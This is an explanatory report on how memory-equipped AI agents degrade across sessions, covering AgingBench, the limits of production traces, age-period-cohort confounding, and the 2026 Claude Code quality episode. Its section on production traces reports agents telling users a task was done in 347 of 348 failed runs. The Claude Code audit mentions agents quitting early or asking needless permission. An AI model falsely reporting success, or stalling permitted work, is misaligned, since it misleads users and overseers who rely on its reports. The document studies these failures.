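# Measuring how AI agents degrade over many sessions: production traces and controlled longitudinal tests

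## What does it mean for an agent to get worse over many sessions?

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop so it can call tools, read the results and do work for a user. Many agents also keep a memory. A personal assistant may save notes about its user's diet and appointments, and a coding agent may keep files about its project. The agent draws on these notes in conversations weeks or months later. Such an agent can become less reliable with use even if nobody changes its model. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) call this decline aging and present AgingBench, a test they built to measure it.

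A session is one bounded conversation or work episode. When it ends, only what the software wrote to memory or to a workspace survives. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts and memory. The memory store is the persistent record the agent draws on in later sessions. It can be a database of past messages, a list of extracted facts, a running summary, or a notebook that the model itself edits.

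### How an agent changes while its model stays the same

A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, can be identical in an agent's first session and its two-hundredth. But the model's answer also depends on the text in its prompt, and some of that text comes from the memory store. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian et al., 2026) describes the path from past interactions to an answer as a chain of three functions. In the write stage, the memory system turns the history of interactions $H$ into a memory $M = I(H)$. In the retrieval stage, it selects the part of that memory to use for a question or task $q$, $C = R(q, M)$. In the use stage, the model produces an answer from that selection, $\hat{y} = G(q, C)$.

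Zhu and colleagues formulate the write stage session by session:

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t; \theta)$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory at session $t$, $H_t$ is that session's dialogue, $U$ is the system's procedure for writing memory, and $\theta$ is its settings, including the model that does the writing. The memory changes even if $\theta$ stays fixed. Each new memory depends on the old memory and the latest session, not on the full history. If the system discards the raw conversations, a detail lost from $M_t$ cannot come back unless the user mentions it again.

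Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that groceries should cost at most 600 euros a month. At the write stage, the system might save the sentence word for word, extract a short entry ("grocery budget: 600 euros"), or summarize it as "careful about food spending", which loses the figure. In June the user asks for a meal plan. At the retrieval stage, a search ranks the stored entries by their similarity to the request and passes only the top few to the model. It may miss the budget because the request doesn't mention money. (Some systems skip the search and put the whole memory into the prompt.) At the use stage, the budget is in the prompt, perhaps next to an older budget or a sister's budget, and the model still has to pick the right one and plan within it.

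One case from AgingBench shows how hard it is to tell these stages apart from an agent's answers. A simulated user mentions a budget app called PennyTrack in session 6 and says in session 7 that it works with a banking service called ZephyrBank. In sessions 34 and 40, the user talks about another person's app, which works with StarlingBank. At session 50, Zhu and colleagues asked seven memory systems which banking service the user's budget app works with. Six answered StarlingBank. One, a plain search over the raw conversations, had found both bank names but missed the messages that showed whose app was whose. Another, Mem0, extracts facts from each exchange and had saved no entry linking ZephyrBank to PennyTrack. A third kept a running summary that no longer mentioned ZephyrBank. AgingBench attributes three of the six failures to retrieval and three to writing.

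Independent studies have found failures at each stage, but their results differ on which stage matters most. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested every combination of three ways of writing memory and three ways of searching it on questions about long conversations. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% across search methods, but varied by only 3 to 8 points across writing methods. Most failures appeared at retrieval. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, points more towards the use stage. In 25 of the 55 test episodes where the search returned the correct, latest value, the agent failed to act on it. This sample is small, but the difference in tasks probably explains part of the disagreement, since answering a direct question about a fact is easier than noticing that a fact is relevant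 to a task.

### The four mechanisms

Zhu and colleagues sort the failures that build up over a deployment into four mechanisms.

Compression aging is the loss of details when the system writes or rewrites memory in shorter form. The system must choose what to keep before anyone knows what the user will ask. In one AgingBench run, the user mentioned in session 4 that they were loyal to a skincare brand, VelvetEssence. A summarizing memory at first kept this detail about 40% of the way through its text. As the summary grew, the detail moved towards the end, and by session 30 it was 93% of the way through. The summary then repeatedly exceeded its word limit, and the software cut the excess from the end, which had removed the brand by session 35.

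Interference aging occurs when an agent fails to find or pick the right fact because similar ones have accumulated. The project page for AgingBench's *Your Agents Are Aging Too* gives the example of a software team that sets a target of 85% for test coverage, the share of code that automatic tests run. Some sessions later, the team reports reaching 87%. When asked for the target, the agent answers 87%, even though both records are intact and neither fact has changed.

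Revision aging occurs when the agent answers with an outdated value. In an example from the same page, a user with a shellfish allergy reports in session 3 that an allergist has added squid and octopus to the list. In session 8 the agent approves an order of calamari, which is squid. In a harder form, the agent must derive a value from a series of updates, such as a budget before its last change or the number of times it has changed.

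Maintenance aging is the loss of stored knowledge through an operation on the agent itself. An operator may replace the model that writes the memory, move the stored memory to another system, or delete old transcripts to save space. In AgingBench's example, an assistant can at first name a shop's best-selling product of 2022 and its sales of 4,892 units. After the operator deletes the transcripts, only a vague summary remains, and the assistant can refer only to a few popular fitness products.

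Whether a decline is gradual or sudden is weak evidence about its cause. Compression and interference grow with accumulation, because the longer an agent runs, the more it has to shorten and the more similar entries its memory holds. Revision and maintenance follow discrete events, such as a changed fact or a replaced model. Zhu and colleagues present this division as conceptual, and in practice the categories overlap. The calamari error counts as revision, yet AgingBench explains it by the loss of the words "squid" and "octopus" when the summary was rewritten, which is compression. Accumulation can also lead to a sudden decline. In one run, a model that managed its own notebook deleted 86 notes in a single update after session 24 and kept five. Each revision also leaves an old value in any store that never deletes, where it competes with the current one. *Agent Memory* (2026), a study of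 how memory systems behave under long workloads, reports that many current systems let memory grow indefinitely and have no policy for removing stale entries.

### Declines with other causes

An agent can also get worse within one long task or conversation as errors accumulate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured this in nine models, most of them small or now outdated. On a tool-use task, one of them, Qwen2.5-72B, succeeded in every trial when the task took four steps and in 13% of trials when it took sixteen. Starting a new session fixes this kind of decline, but it doesn't fix a damaged memory store, which carries over.

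Providers also replace models, edit hidden instructions and adjust default settings, and a user may then get worse answers even though the memory store is intact. A new model may reason less well, and it may also drop facts when it next rewrites the notes. Only the lost facts count as maintenance aging. Zhu and colleagues separate the two effects by replacing the model that writes the memory while keeping the model that answers the questions.

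### What a production trace records

A production trace is the logged record of a deployed agent's real sessions, and telemetry is the collection of such records. A trace usually consists of spans, each describing one operation, such as a model or tool call. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of fault detection, an agent run typically produced tens to a few hundred spans. Each span included an identifier, type, status, start time and duration, and, subject to filtering, the operation's input and output. Some spans covered memory operations.

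Many traces hold less than that. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, publishes rules for AI systems. In the April 2026 version, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers the model requested and the model that responded, the number of tokens in and out, the type of any error, and a conversation identifier. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name and version if the application supplies them. By default, the software should not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs, because these are often large and sensitive. An operator can turn capture on, or store the text separately with its own access controls. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems that handle sensitive data. The arguments and results of tool calls are also optional. The standard operations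 include retrieval but not writing to memory, and the conversation identifier links the messages of one conversation, not a user's successive sessions. The rules are still in development, and OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* have since moved to their own repository, so these details may have changed.

A standard trace of the June meal plan request would show when it arrived, which model answered it, how many tokens it took, and that no error occurred. An operator who had switched on full capture could also read the plan. But nothing in the trace would identify 600 euros as the correct budget. To learn that, someone would have to find the March session, confirm that the user never revised the figure, and inspect the memory store as it stood in June. The operator may have no copy of that version of the store. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that several memory failures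 look alike in a log unless the analyst already knows what the agent should have written down.

The status fields help little, because these failures tend to look like successes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a calendar service that had renamed its participants field from "attendees" to "guests". Agents that had used the older version often kept writing "attendees". The service accepted the call, ignored the unknown field and stored an event with no participants. Across this and similar changes, with complete documentation available to the agents, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with a message telling the user that the task was done. A trace of such a run would show an accepted call and a final message reporting success. The study's services were designed to accept outdated calls silently, so the figure describes only silent failures.

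### The longitudinal memory effect

"Getting worse" implies a comparison, and the choice of comparison decides what one has measured. The longitudinal memory effect is the change in performance that the agent's accumulated memory causes, with model, harness, user and task held fixed. If $S(M, q)$ is the agent's success rate on a set of tasks $q$ when it works from memory $M$, the effect at session $t$ is

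$$\Delta_t = S(M_t, q) - S(M_{\text{ref}}, q)$$

where $M_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference memory. A positive value means that the accumulated memory helps, and a negative value means that it harms. Aging is the harmful case. The definition covers maintenance as well, provided that the same model answers from both memories: the comparison is then between the store after the operation and the store as it would have been without it.

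Xu and colleagues' experiment comes close to this design. Six models carried out the same final tasks under three conditions: no experience of the service, experience of its current version, and experience of a version that had since changed. In one set of trials, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, for instance that priority runs from 1 to 4 but not which end is urgent. Agents without experience succeeded in 63% of these tasks. Experience of the current version raised this by 37 points to 100%, and out-of-date experience lowered it by 40 points to 23%. The main experiment used a single earlier task in the same conversation, not months of sessions. However, Xu and colleagues found the same failure when the experience was stored in memory files or retrieved notes, and it grew with the number of earlier tasks.

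A memory system's measured gain or loss depends on the reference as much as on the system itself. He et al. compared dedicated memory systems with a plain search over the raw conversations, and they state that their reported gains and losses are relative to that baseline. On LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, the memory system MemoryOS scored 80.0% with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The same model scored 17.6% with no history and 90.0% when it could search the raw conversations twice. MemoryOS therefore scored about 62 points higher than no history and 10 points lower than search. Neither difference measures aging, for which the natural reference is the agent's own memory at an earlier session, tested on facts that it should still hold.

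Production traces supply only one side of this comparison. They record what the agent did with the memory it had, on whatever the user asked that day, and no user repeats the same request to a copy of the agent with last month's memory. Zhu and colleagues conclude that aging is "plausibly hard to measure in noisy production traces" because the signal is mixed with everything else that changes. They give this as a reason to generate artificial histories in which they control every fact and know every correct answer. Their argument is one sentence in an appendix, unsupported by measurements from real traces, and they leave the check against production telemetry as an open problem. They claim both that the longitudinal effect of memory is too hard to separate from other changes in traces and that controlled histories show it cleanly, and either claim could be wrong without the other.

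## Why can a trend in production traces not be read as memory degradation?

Suppose an operator keeps a year of traces from an assistant with memory, grades each session as a success or a failure, and plots the success rate by month. A falling line may reflect memory degradation, but it may also reflect confounders, which are other things that change along with memory and affect performance. Confounders can make the line fall while every memory store is sound, or rise while they all decay. Because they don't all push the line in the same direction, the operator can't assume that the true decline is always larger or always smaller than the plotted one.

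### What else changes over the same months

Users learn, which raises the success rate. After half a year with an assistant, people tend to write clearer requests and know which jobs it does badly. Some of this learning compensates for failing memory. A user whose assistant has twice forgotten the 600-euro grocery budget may start to repeat the figure in every request. The meal plans are then correct, and the trace shows a series of successes with no sign that the assistant forgot the budget.

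Users also bring harder tasks as they gain confidence, which lowers the success rate. In *Economic primitives*, the January edition of its Economic Index studies of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) had the model judge whether conversations had achieved their goal. Claude rated 78% of conversations about everyday personal matters as successful, but only 61% of those about software development. Someone who starts with household questions and moves on to programming will therefore seem to be getting worse help. The work can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of the coding agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Over those seven months, the estimated market value of the average session's work rose by 27%, and the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Success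 in sessions that produced code also rose, perhaps because better models or more skilled users outweighed the harder work, or because the more valuable work was not much harder.

The user base changes too. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use grew from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes this partly to school holidays and partly to new, more casual users. As a rough illustration, if 78% of personal conversations and 61% of all others succeeded, this shift alone would raise the overall success rate by 1.2 points in three months, even though the help had not improved. Newcomers also have less practice, which pushes the rate down. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) also found that personal use rose from around 35% of chats on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

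Dissatisfied users leave, which usually raises the average success rate among those who remain. Take 100 equally active users, of whom 80 succeed in 70% of their sessions and 20, whose assistants have badly damaged memories, succeed in 50%. The average is 66%. If half of the 20 leave, it rises to 67.8%, although no assistant has improved. This survivorship bias is a particular problem here because memory degradation can itself cause users to leave. There is some evidence that people who get the least from an agent give up soonest. Anthropic found that when Claude Code sessions ran into trouble, users whom Claude rated as novices abandoned 19% of them, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. An abandoned session here is one that failed without producing any code, so these figures don't measure how many users left the product.

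Operators replace models and edit prompts to raise the success rate. Most of these updates probably do, but an update can also lower it, as happened in Claude Code in 2026. An update usually reaches many users at about the same time, so it can change the success rate of old and new accounts together.

The grader may also become stricter or more lenient. Few operators can have people read millions of transcripts, so they use a model to grade them, and switching to a stricter model can make success appear to decline when performance hasn't changed. Anthropic used Sonnet 4 to classify conversations for one edition of the Economic Index and Sonnet 4.5 for the next. It had found earlier that different models can give different labels, though the effects tend to be modest. Even a modest effect can matter, because the decline an operator is looking for may be only a point or so a month. The evidence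 a grader sees can also change with the user. Anthropic's strictest measure of success in Claude Code counts explicit confirmation from the user as evidence, and Anthropic suggests that managers may score well partly because they are more likely to say when they got what they wanted. If users stop confirming success after a few months, the measure will fall even if the assistant performs just as well.

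Zhu and colleagues found in their controlled tests that a well-formed reply can hide a lost value. Even a stable grader can miss this kind of error in production traces because it has no answer key. If such replies become more common as memory grows, the grader misses more errors each month, and the measured trend looks better than the true one.

### What Anthropic found about long-standing users

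*Learning curves*, the March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), used a sample of about 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. It compared "high-tenure" users, who had signed up at least six months earlier, with all other users. Claude again judged which conversations had succeeded.

High-tenure users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than other users. To check whether they simply brought different tasks, Anthropic compared the two groups within narrowly defined tasks, such as financial analysis and valuation of specific companies, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. When it also held the model, the type of use and the country constant, the gap was about 4 points. The results were similar however Anthropic defined high tenure.

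The drop from 5 points to 3 is a little surprising. If experienced users mainly brought harder tasks, comparing users within the same task should have widened the gap. It narrowed, so on balance they brought the kinds of tasks in which conversations succeed more often. They may still have attempted harder versions of each task. As Anthropic pointed out in January, "debugging" can mean correcting a small error in one function or restructuring an entire codebase. If experienced users bring more of the large jobs, the 4 points understate their advantage.

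The two groups also differed in other ways. High-tenure users were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work. With each additional year of tenure, users' prompts took almost one more year of schooling to understand. The requests with the highest average user tenure included AI research and startup fundraising, while those with the lowest included haikus, sports scores and food for a party. The timing of the sample added to the contrast, because Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.6, at about the same time and its Super Bowl advertisements were bringing in many first-time users.

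Anthropic warns that long-standing users selected themselves, so the gap may come from stable traits. Early adopters may be more technical, for example. It also warns that the study observes only people who stayed, which leaves out those who signed up a year earlier, had poor results and left. Anthropic considers learning by doing a plausible explanation and argues that its controls rule out simple alternatives, such as a different choice of tasks. But it expects to need data over a longer period to separate learning from selection and survivorship. The Decoder, a news site, reported the finding less carefully, under the heading "AI skill improves with practice".

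The study was not about memory, and its controls don't include whether a user had memory switched on or what it contained. The 4-point gap is the combined effect of everything that still differs between the groups after the controls. Memory could lower long-standing users' results by 3 points while learning and selection raise them by 7. Memory could also raise them by 2 points, with learning and selection adding the other 2. So the result neither shows aging nor rules it out.

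Tenure is a poor proxy for the age of a user's stored memory in this sample. Anthropic lists persistent memory among the product changes on Claude.ai between August and November 2025, and everyone in the high-tenure group had signed up by early August. A user who joined in 2023 and one who joined in July 2025 could therefore have had memories of the same age in February 2026, about six months at most.

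### Memory age, date and start date

A one-week sample compares different people on the same dates. Following the same people for months would remove stable differences between them, but some existing data doesn't allow this. The Claude Code sample contains about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each. Requests on Anthropic's interface for developers arrive with nothing that links them to earlier exchanges, so Anthropic could analyze them only one at a time. Even complete histories of every user would not isolate memory degradation, because anything else that changed over those months would also affect the results.

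Demographers and sociologists call this the age-period-cohort problem. A disease may become more common because people get older (age), because of events in a given year (period), or because people born at different times differ (cohort). For an assistant with memory, age is the time since the memory store began. Period is the calendar date, which brings new models, prompts and graders. Cohort is the user's start date, since people who joined at different times may differ in skill and in what they ask for. If a user's memory starts when the user does, then for every session

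$$\text{memory age} = \text{date} - \text{start date}.$$

Suppose that each of the three affects the success rate $y$ along a straight line:

$$y = \text{constant} + a\,(\text{age}) + p\,(\text{date}) + c\,(\text{cohort})$$

Here $a$, $p$ and $c$ are the effects of memory age, calendar date and start date on the success rate, in percentage points per month. When an analyst follows one user, the start date stays fixed while age and date both advance, so the success rate changes by $a + p$ each month. When the analyst compares users within a single week, the date is fixed, and a user whose memory is one month older started one month earlier, so the difference in success rate is $a - c$. Anything else the analyst can learn about these slopes from the data follows from those two quantities. For example, the trend among brand-new users, $c + p$, is the first minus the second. Two quantities aren't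 enough to determine all three slopes.

Adding any number $s$ to both $a$ and $c$ and subtracting it from $p$ leaves $a + p$ and $c - a$ unchanged, so every predicted success rate also stays the same. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) explains that the changes offset each other completely. As a result, *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) states, infinitely many solutions fit the data identically.

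More data don't help, because the problem remains "even with a sample of infinite size", as Fosse and Winship write in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* (2019). A company with a billion logged sessions could estimate $a + p$ very precisely and still not know whether $a$ is positive or negative. Fosse and Winship's review *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (2019) explains that choosing a different study design doesn't avoid the problem either. A snapshot of people of different ages measures the age effect minus the cohort effect, and a study that follows one cohort measures the age effect plus the period effect. Anthropic's tenure gap is a snapshot, so it doesn't separate the effect of tenure from that of start date, let alone isolate the effect of memory.

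For agents there is a further difficulty, which is worse. If memory starts with the account, memory age and user tenure are the same number in every session. The slope $a$ then has two parts, the effect of memory $m$ and the effect of the user's learning $u$:

$$a = m + u$$

Even an analyst who knew $p$ and $c$ exactly would learn only this sum. Demographers can compare people of the same age who were born in different years, but an operator whose users all got memory on their first day has no long-tenured users whose memory was started recently.

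### A worked example

Suppose an assistant's accumulating memory lowers a user's success rate by 1 percentage point each month, while the user's growing skill raises it by 1.5 points and model updates raise it by 0.5. A user who succeeded in 60% of sessions in January will succeed in 65% in June. The log shows only the net gain of 1 point a month, with no sign that memory is doing harm.

Now suppose that each month's new users also start out 0.3 points less capable than the previous month's. The true slopes are then $a = -1 + 1.5 = 0.5$, $p = 0.5$ and $c = -0.3$. The table lists them alongside three false explanations that fit equally well.

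| Explanation | $a$: memory and learning | $p$: date | $c$: start date | Same user, per month ($a + p$) | Same week, per month of tenure ($a - c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| New users are as capable as old ones | +0.8 | +0.2 | 0 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Model updates have no effect | +1.0 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Updates help greatly, and long use does harm | −1.5 | +2.5 | −2.3 | +1.0 | +0.8 |

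All four give the same success rate for every user in every month, so no test of fit can show which is right. Someone who joined in April succeeds in 62.6% of sessions in June under each. The estimated effect of long use therefore depends on what the analyst assumes about updates. If updates have no effect, long use raises success by one point a month, but if they add 2.5 points a month, long use lowers it by 1.5.

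Even if we know the true value, $a = 0.5$, we can't tell how much of it comes from memory. Here, memory subtracts 1 point and users' learning adds 1.5, but $a$ would be the same if memory had no effect and learning added 0.5, or if memory added 0.5 and users learned nothing.

Real effects are rarely perfectly linear, which helps somewhat because analysts can estimate the bends in each effect without further assumptions. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* notes this, citing work from 1983. Suppose an assistant's running summary reaches its word limit after about six months, and the software then starts cutting facts. Performance would turn downwards at a memory age of about six months for all users, whatever date they joined. A model update would instead affect all users on the same date, so the analyst could tell the two apart.

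But the rate at which the user learns can change too. Suppose the user of the invented assistant stops learning after six months. The combined slope $a$ then falls from +0.5 to −1. Memory had been lowering performance by 1 point a month all along, but the user's progress had hidden this, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that memory was harmless for the first six months and then began to fail.

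Another objection is to the equation itself. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) argues that the main error in this kind of analysis is the conceptual one of assuming that age, period and cohort have separate effects that simply add up. The objection is strong for agents, because a new model may cope better than its predecessor with a notebook full of outdated entries. If memory lowers performance by 1 point a month before the update and 0.4 after it, there is no single value of $m$ to find. A more realistic equation would include such interactions, but it would be harder to solve, since Fosse and Winship note that each interaction makes the identification problem worse.

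### What would break the tie

Any analyst who reports a single answer has added an assumption, stated or not. A common one in the social sciences is that two neighboring groups, such as people who started in March and people who started in April, have exactly the same effect. Fosse and Winship report that the results are very sensitive to which groups the analyst chooses, even though the model fits the data equally well whatever the choice.

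They recommend stating a defensible range and working out what follows from it. The operator of the invented assistant could run every model version on a fixed set of tasks that need no memory. Suppose the results show that updates add between 0.3 and 0.8 points a month. Since $a + p = 1$, the slope $a$ must lie between 0.2 and 0.7, provided that nothing else changes with the date. To estimate memory's effect, $m$, the operator must also put bounds on how much the user's learning adds. If it adds between 0 and 2 points a month, then $m$ lies between −1.8 and +0.7, a range that includes both serious harm and a clear benefit. A narrower range for learning would settle whether memory helps or harms, but it would need evidence from outside the log.

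Some events can do better than assumptions because they put the clocks out of step.

Staggering updates separates the effect of the model from the effect of the date. If half of the users get a new model in March and the other half in April, the difference between the halves during March measures the update's effect, because both are observed in the same month. In the example, this would show that updates add 0.5 points a month and, if nothing else changed with the date, that $a$ is 0.5. It would not separate the effects of memory and learning. The comparison also fails if keen users get the update first, which is a reason to choose the halves at random. If the new model rewrites the users' notes, the difference combines the effect of its skill with that of any maintenance aging it causes.

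Memory age can be separated from tenure when memory is introduced after some users have already joined. Suppose the operator switches memory on for all existing accounts on one day, and every later account has it from the start. In any given week, the older accounts then all have memories of the same age, regardless of tenure. A snapshot of these accounts therefore shows only the effects of learning and start date, $u - c$, which in the example is 1.8 points per month of tenure. Among the newer accounts, the same snapshot shows $m + u - c$, or 0.8 points. Subtracting the older accounts' figure from the newer accounts' gives $m$, the effect of memory, which is −1 point. Persistent memory on Claude.ai arrived after many users had joined, so Anthropic's logs may allow this comparison. However, the calculation requires that early and late users learn at the same rate and that successive cohorts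 change at a steady pace. The changing user base in the Economic Index makes both doubtful, and learning probably slows after the first months.

Memory resets are the most direct of these events. When a user clears the store, memory age returns to zero while tenure, date and start date continue. After a year, the invented user's success rate should jump by 12 points. In practice, people probably clear a memory just after bad results, when some improvement would have come anyway. If the operator clears many stores at once for technical reasons, that bias disappears, but the result also includes the effects of anything else that changed that day. A reset also compares an old memory with an empty one rather than with the same memory at its best. If memory adds 15 points in its first three months and then loses 5 of them, a reset lowers success by 10 points. A reader of the log could tell that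 the memory was useful but not that it had degraded.

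## How hard was it to trace a real decline in Claude Code in 2026?

In March and April 2026, many Claude Code users complained that it had become forgetful and careless. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The models' weights had not changed, and developers who called the models directly were unaffected. The causes of a decline in a deployed agent rarely become public. Because these did, we can check how much could be learned from the complaints and logs beforehand.

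### Three changes on three schedules

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning in sessions once idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the medium setting gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Users could switch back, but most didn't. The 16 April instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more.

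Each change affected different people at different times, and Anthropic writes that together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The first did not affect users who had manually set the effort to high, and the second did not affect those who finished every session in a single sitting. Two faults overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. None of the three was in effect from 10 to 16 April, but two of the most widely shared complaints appeared on 11 and 12 April, according to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026). Some users may not yet have installed the fix, and people also complain about problems that have already ended.

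One of those posts reported a decline that wasn't real. It said Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on BridgeBench, a test of how often models make things up, but the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be noise.

### How the bug imitated memory loss

With each request, Claude Code normally sends the model the conversation so far, including the model's earlier reasoning, which records why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers keep recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After a long pause, the cached copy is gone and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic therefore wanted Claude Code to drop old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, and then go back to sending the full history.

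Because of the bug, once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request kept only the most recent block of reasoning. For example, Claude might decide after the pause to leave a file alone because another program depends on it, then edit the file a few turns later because that reason was no longer in the history. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost. Users noticed that Claude forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Because the history kept changing, requests also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits early.

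The bug damaged only the record of the current session, and a new session started with a clean one, but a user could easily have mistaken these symptoms for a failing memory store. The bug could also have produced something like an aging curve in a log, with success falling as sessions got older, because an older session is more likely to have been idle for an hour at some point.

Idle sessions, which Anthropic described as a corner case, were normal for some people. In his blog post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 open as he wrote and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

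Some users' persistent memory was also growing during these weeks. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md when a session starts. On the forum Hacker News, in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, StanAngeloff described having to add more and more rules to these files, which had been "exploding since around mid-March". By this user's account, the files grew because the results were bad. A log would not show that reason, so an analyst who saw the files grow as the results got worse might conclude that the long files were confusing the agent.

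### Why Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first

In early March, Anthropic began investigating reports that Claude Code had gotten worse. At first it could hardly tell these reports from the normal variation in user feedback, and neither its employees' own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

Two unrelated experiments hid the idle-session bug. One ran only inside the company and involved how servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and everyday use by staff. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

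Conventional unit and integration tests are poor at catching this kind of fault. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compared 35 successive releases of another coding agent, Qwen Code, while keeping the model constant. Quality fell in some releases because of interactions between the harness and the model that these tests could not catch.

The instruction to write less had also passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

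An outside observer could hardly have detected a drop of that size in time. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker that runs 50 coding tasks a day. To be statistically significant, a change has to reach about 13.8 percentage points with 50 results, 4.8 with 350, and 2.3 with 1,400. The instruction was in effect for about four days, or some 200 tasks, which would put the threshold between six and seven points. The tracker would need more than two weeks to detect a 3-point drop. Any test that runs each task in a fresh session would have missed the idle-session bug, however many tasks it ran.

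Users were therefore right about a decline that the company's tests had missed. But Anthropic did not learn what was wrong from the volume of complaints. It credits people who sent feedback from inside the program or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. On 16 April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that the company had answered questions about the complaints by pointing to a six-week-old post about the effort setting. By then, Anthropic had already reversed that setting and fixed the idle-session bug.

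### What the outside audit measured

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, who filed it on GitHub on 2 April. It drew on the logs of the developer Ben Vanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The logs covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. Claude Opus 4.6, the model suspected of getting worse, wrote the analysis.

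Claude read 6.6 files for every edit until 12 February, but 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and Vanik interrupted it about six times as often per tool call. The estimated median length of its reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters to 720 in late February and was near 600 in March. The complaint linked the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users.

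That change did affect the measurements. Between 5 and 12 March, Claude Code stopped saving the text of the reasoning in Vanik's logs. The 10,725 blocks without text contained only a signature, an encrypted string. Vanik estimated the length of the missing text from the signature's length, because the two had correlated at 0.97 in the 7,146 blocks that had both. Nobody could check from the logs alone whether the correlation held after the change. McCanna points out in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* that Anthropic's interface returns a summary, so even the saved text may not have been the full reasoning.

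Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub that hiding the reasoning text changed only what users saw, not how much the model reasoned. He named two other likely causes: the lower effort setting and "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides on each turn how long to reason. Opus 4.6 had used adaptive thinking by default since 9 February. The hidden text cannot explain everything in the audit, because the estimated length of the reasoning had dropped by two thirds before any text disappeared, and the counts of reads and edits came from records of tool calls.

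Another of the audit's figures may reflect a change in what was counted. Vanik's script to stop Claude from quitting early or asking needless permission fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But Vanik had added each trigger phrase after a specific incident, so the script may not have fired earlier only because it did not yet exist.

The baseline is weak too. Most of the January logs were lost. The February logs are probably incomplete as well, because they contain 5,608 user prompts but only 1,498 requests to the model, and every prompt needs at least one request. This undermines the audit's claim that requests rose 80-fold in March. The percentages imply that the early period had roughly 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. Vanik meanwhile went from running at most three sessions in parallel to ten or more, across ten projects. Opus 4.6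 came out in February, so some of the early sessions probably used an older model.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) judged that the symptoms in the audit align closely with the three causes in the postmortem. The dates fit less well. Claude's reads per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and about three quarters of that fall, to 3.2, had happened by the last week of February, days before the first of the three changes. The audit ended on 1 April, so it covers one week of the idle-session bug and none of the instruction to write less. The postmortem confirms that the lower effort setting hurt users, but most of the fall in Vanik's ratio needs another explanation, which could be adaptive thinking, the new model, the new way of working or the thin early data.

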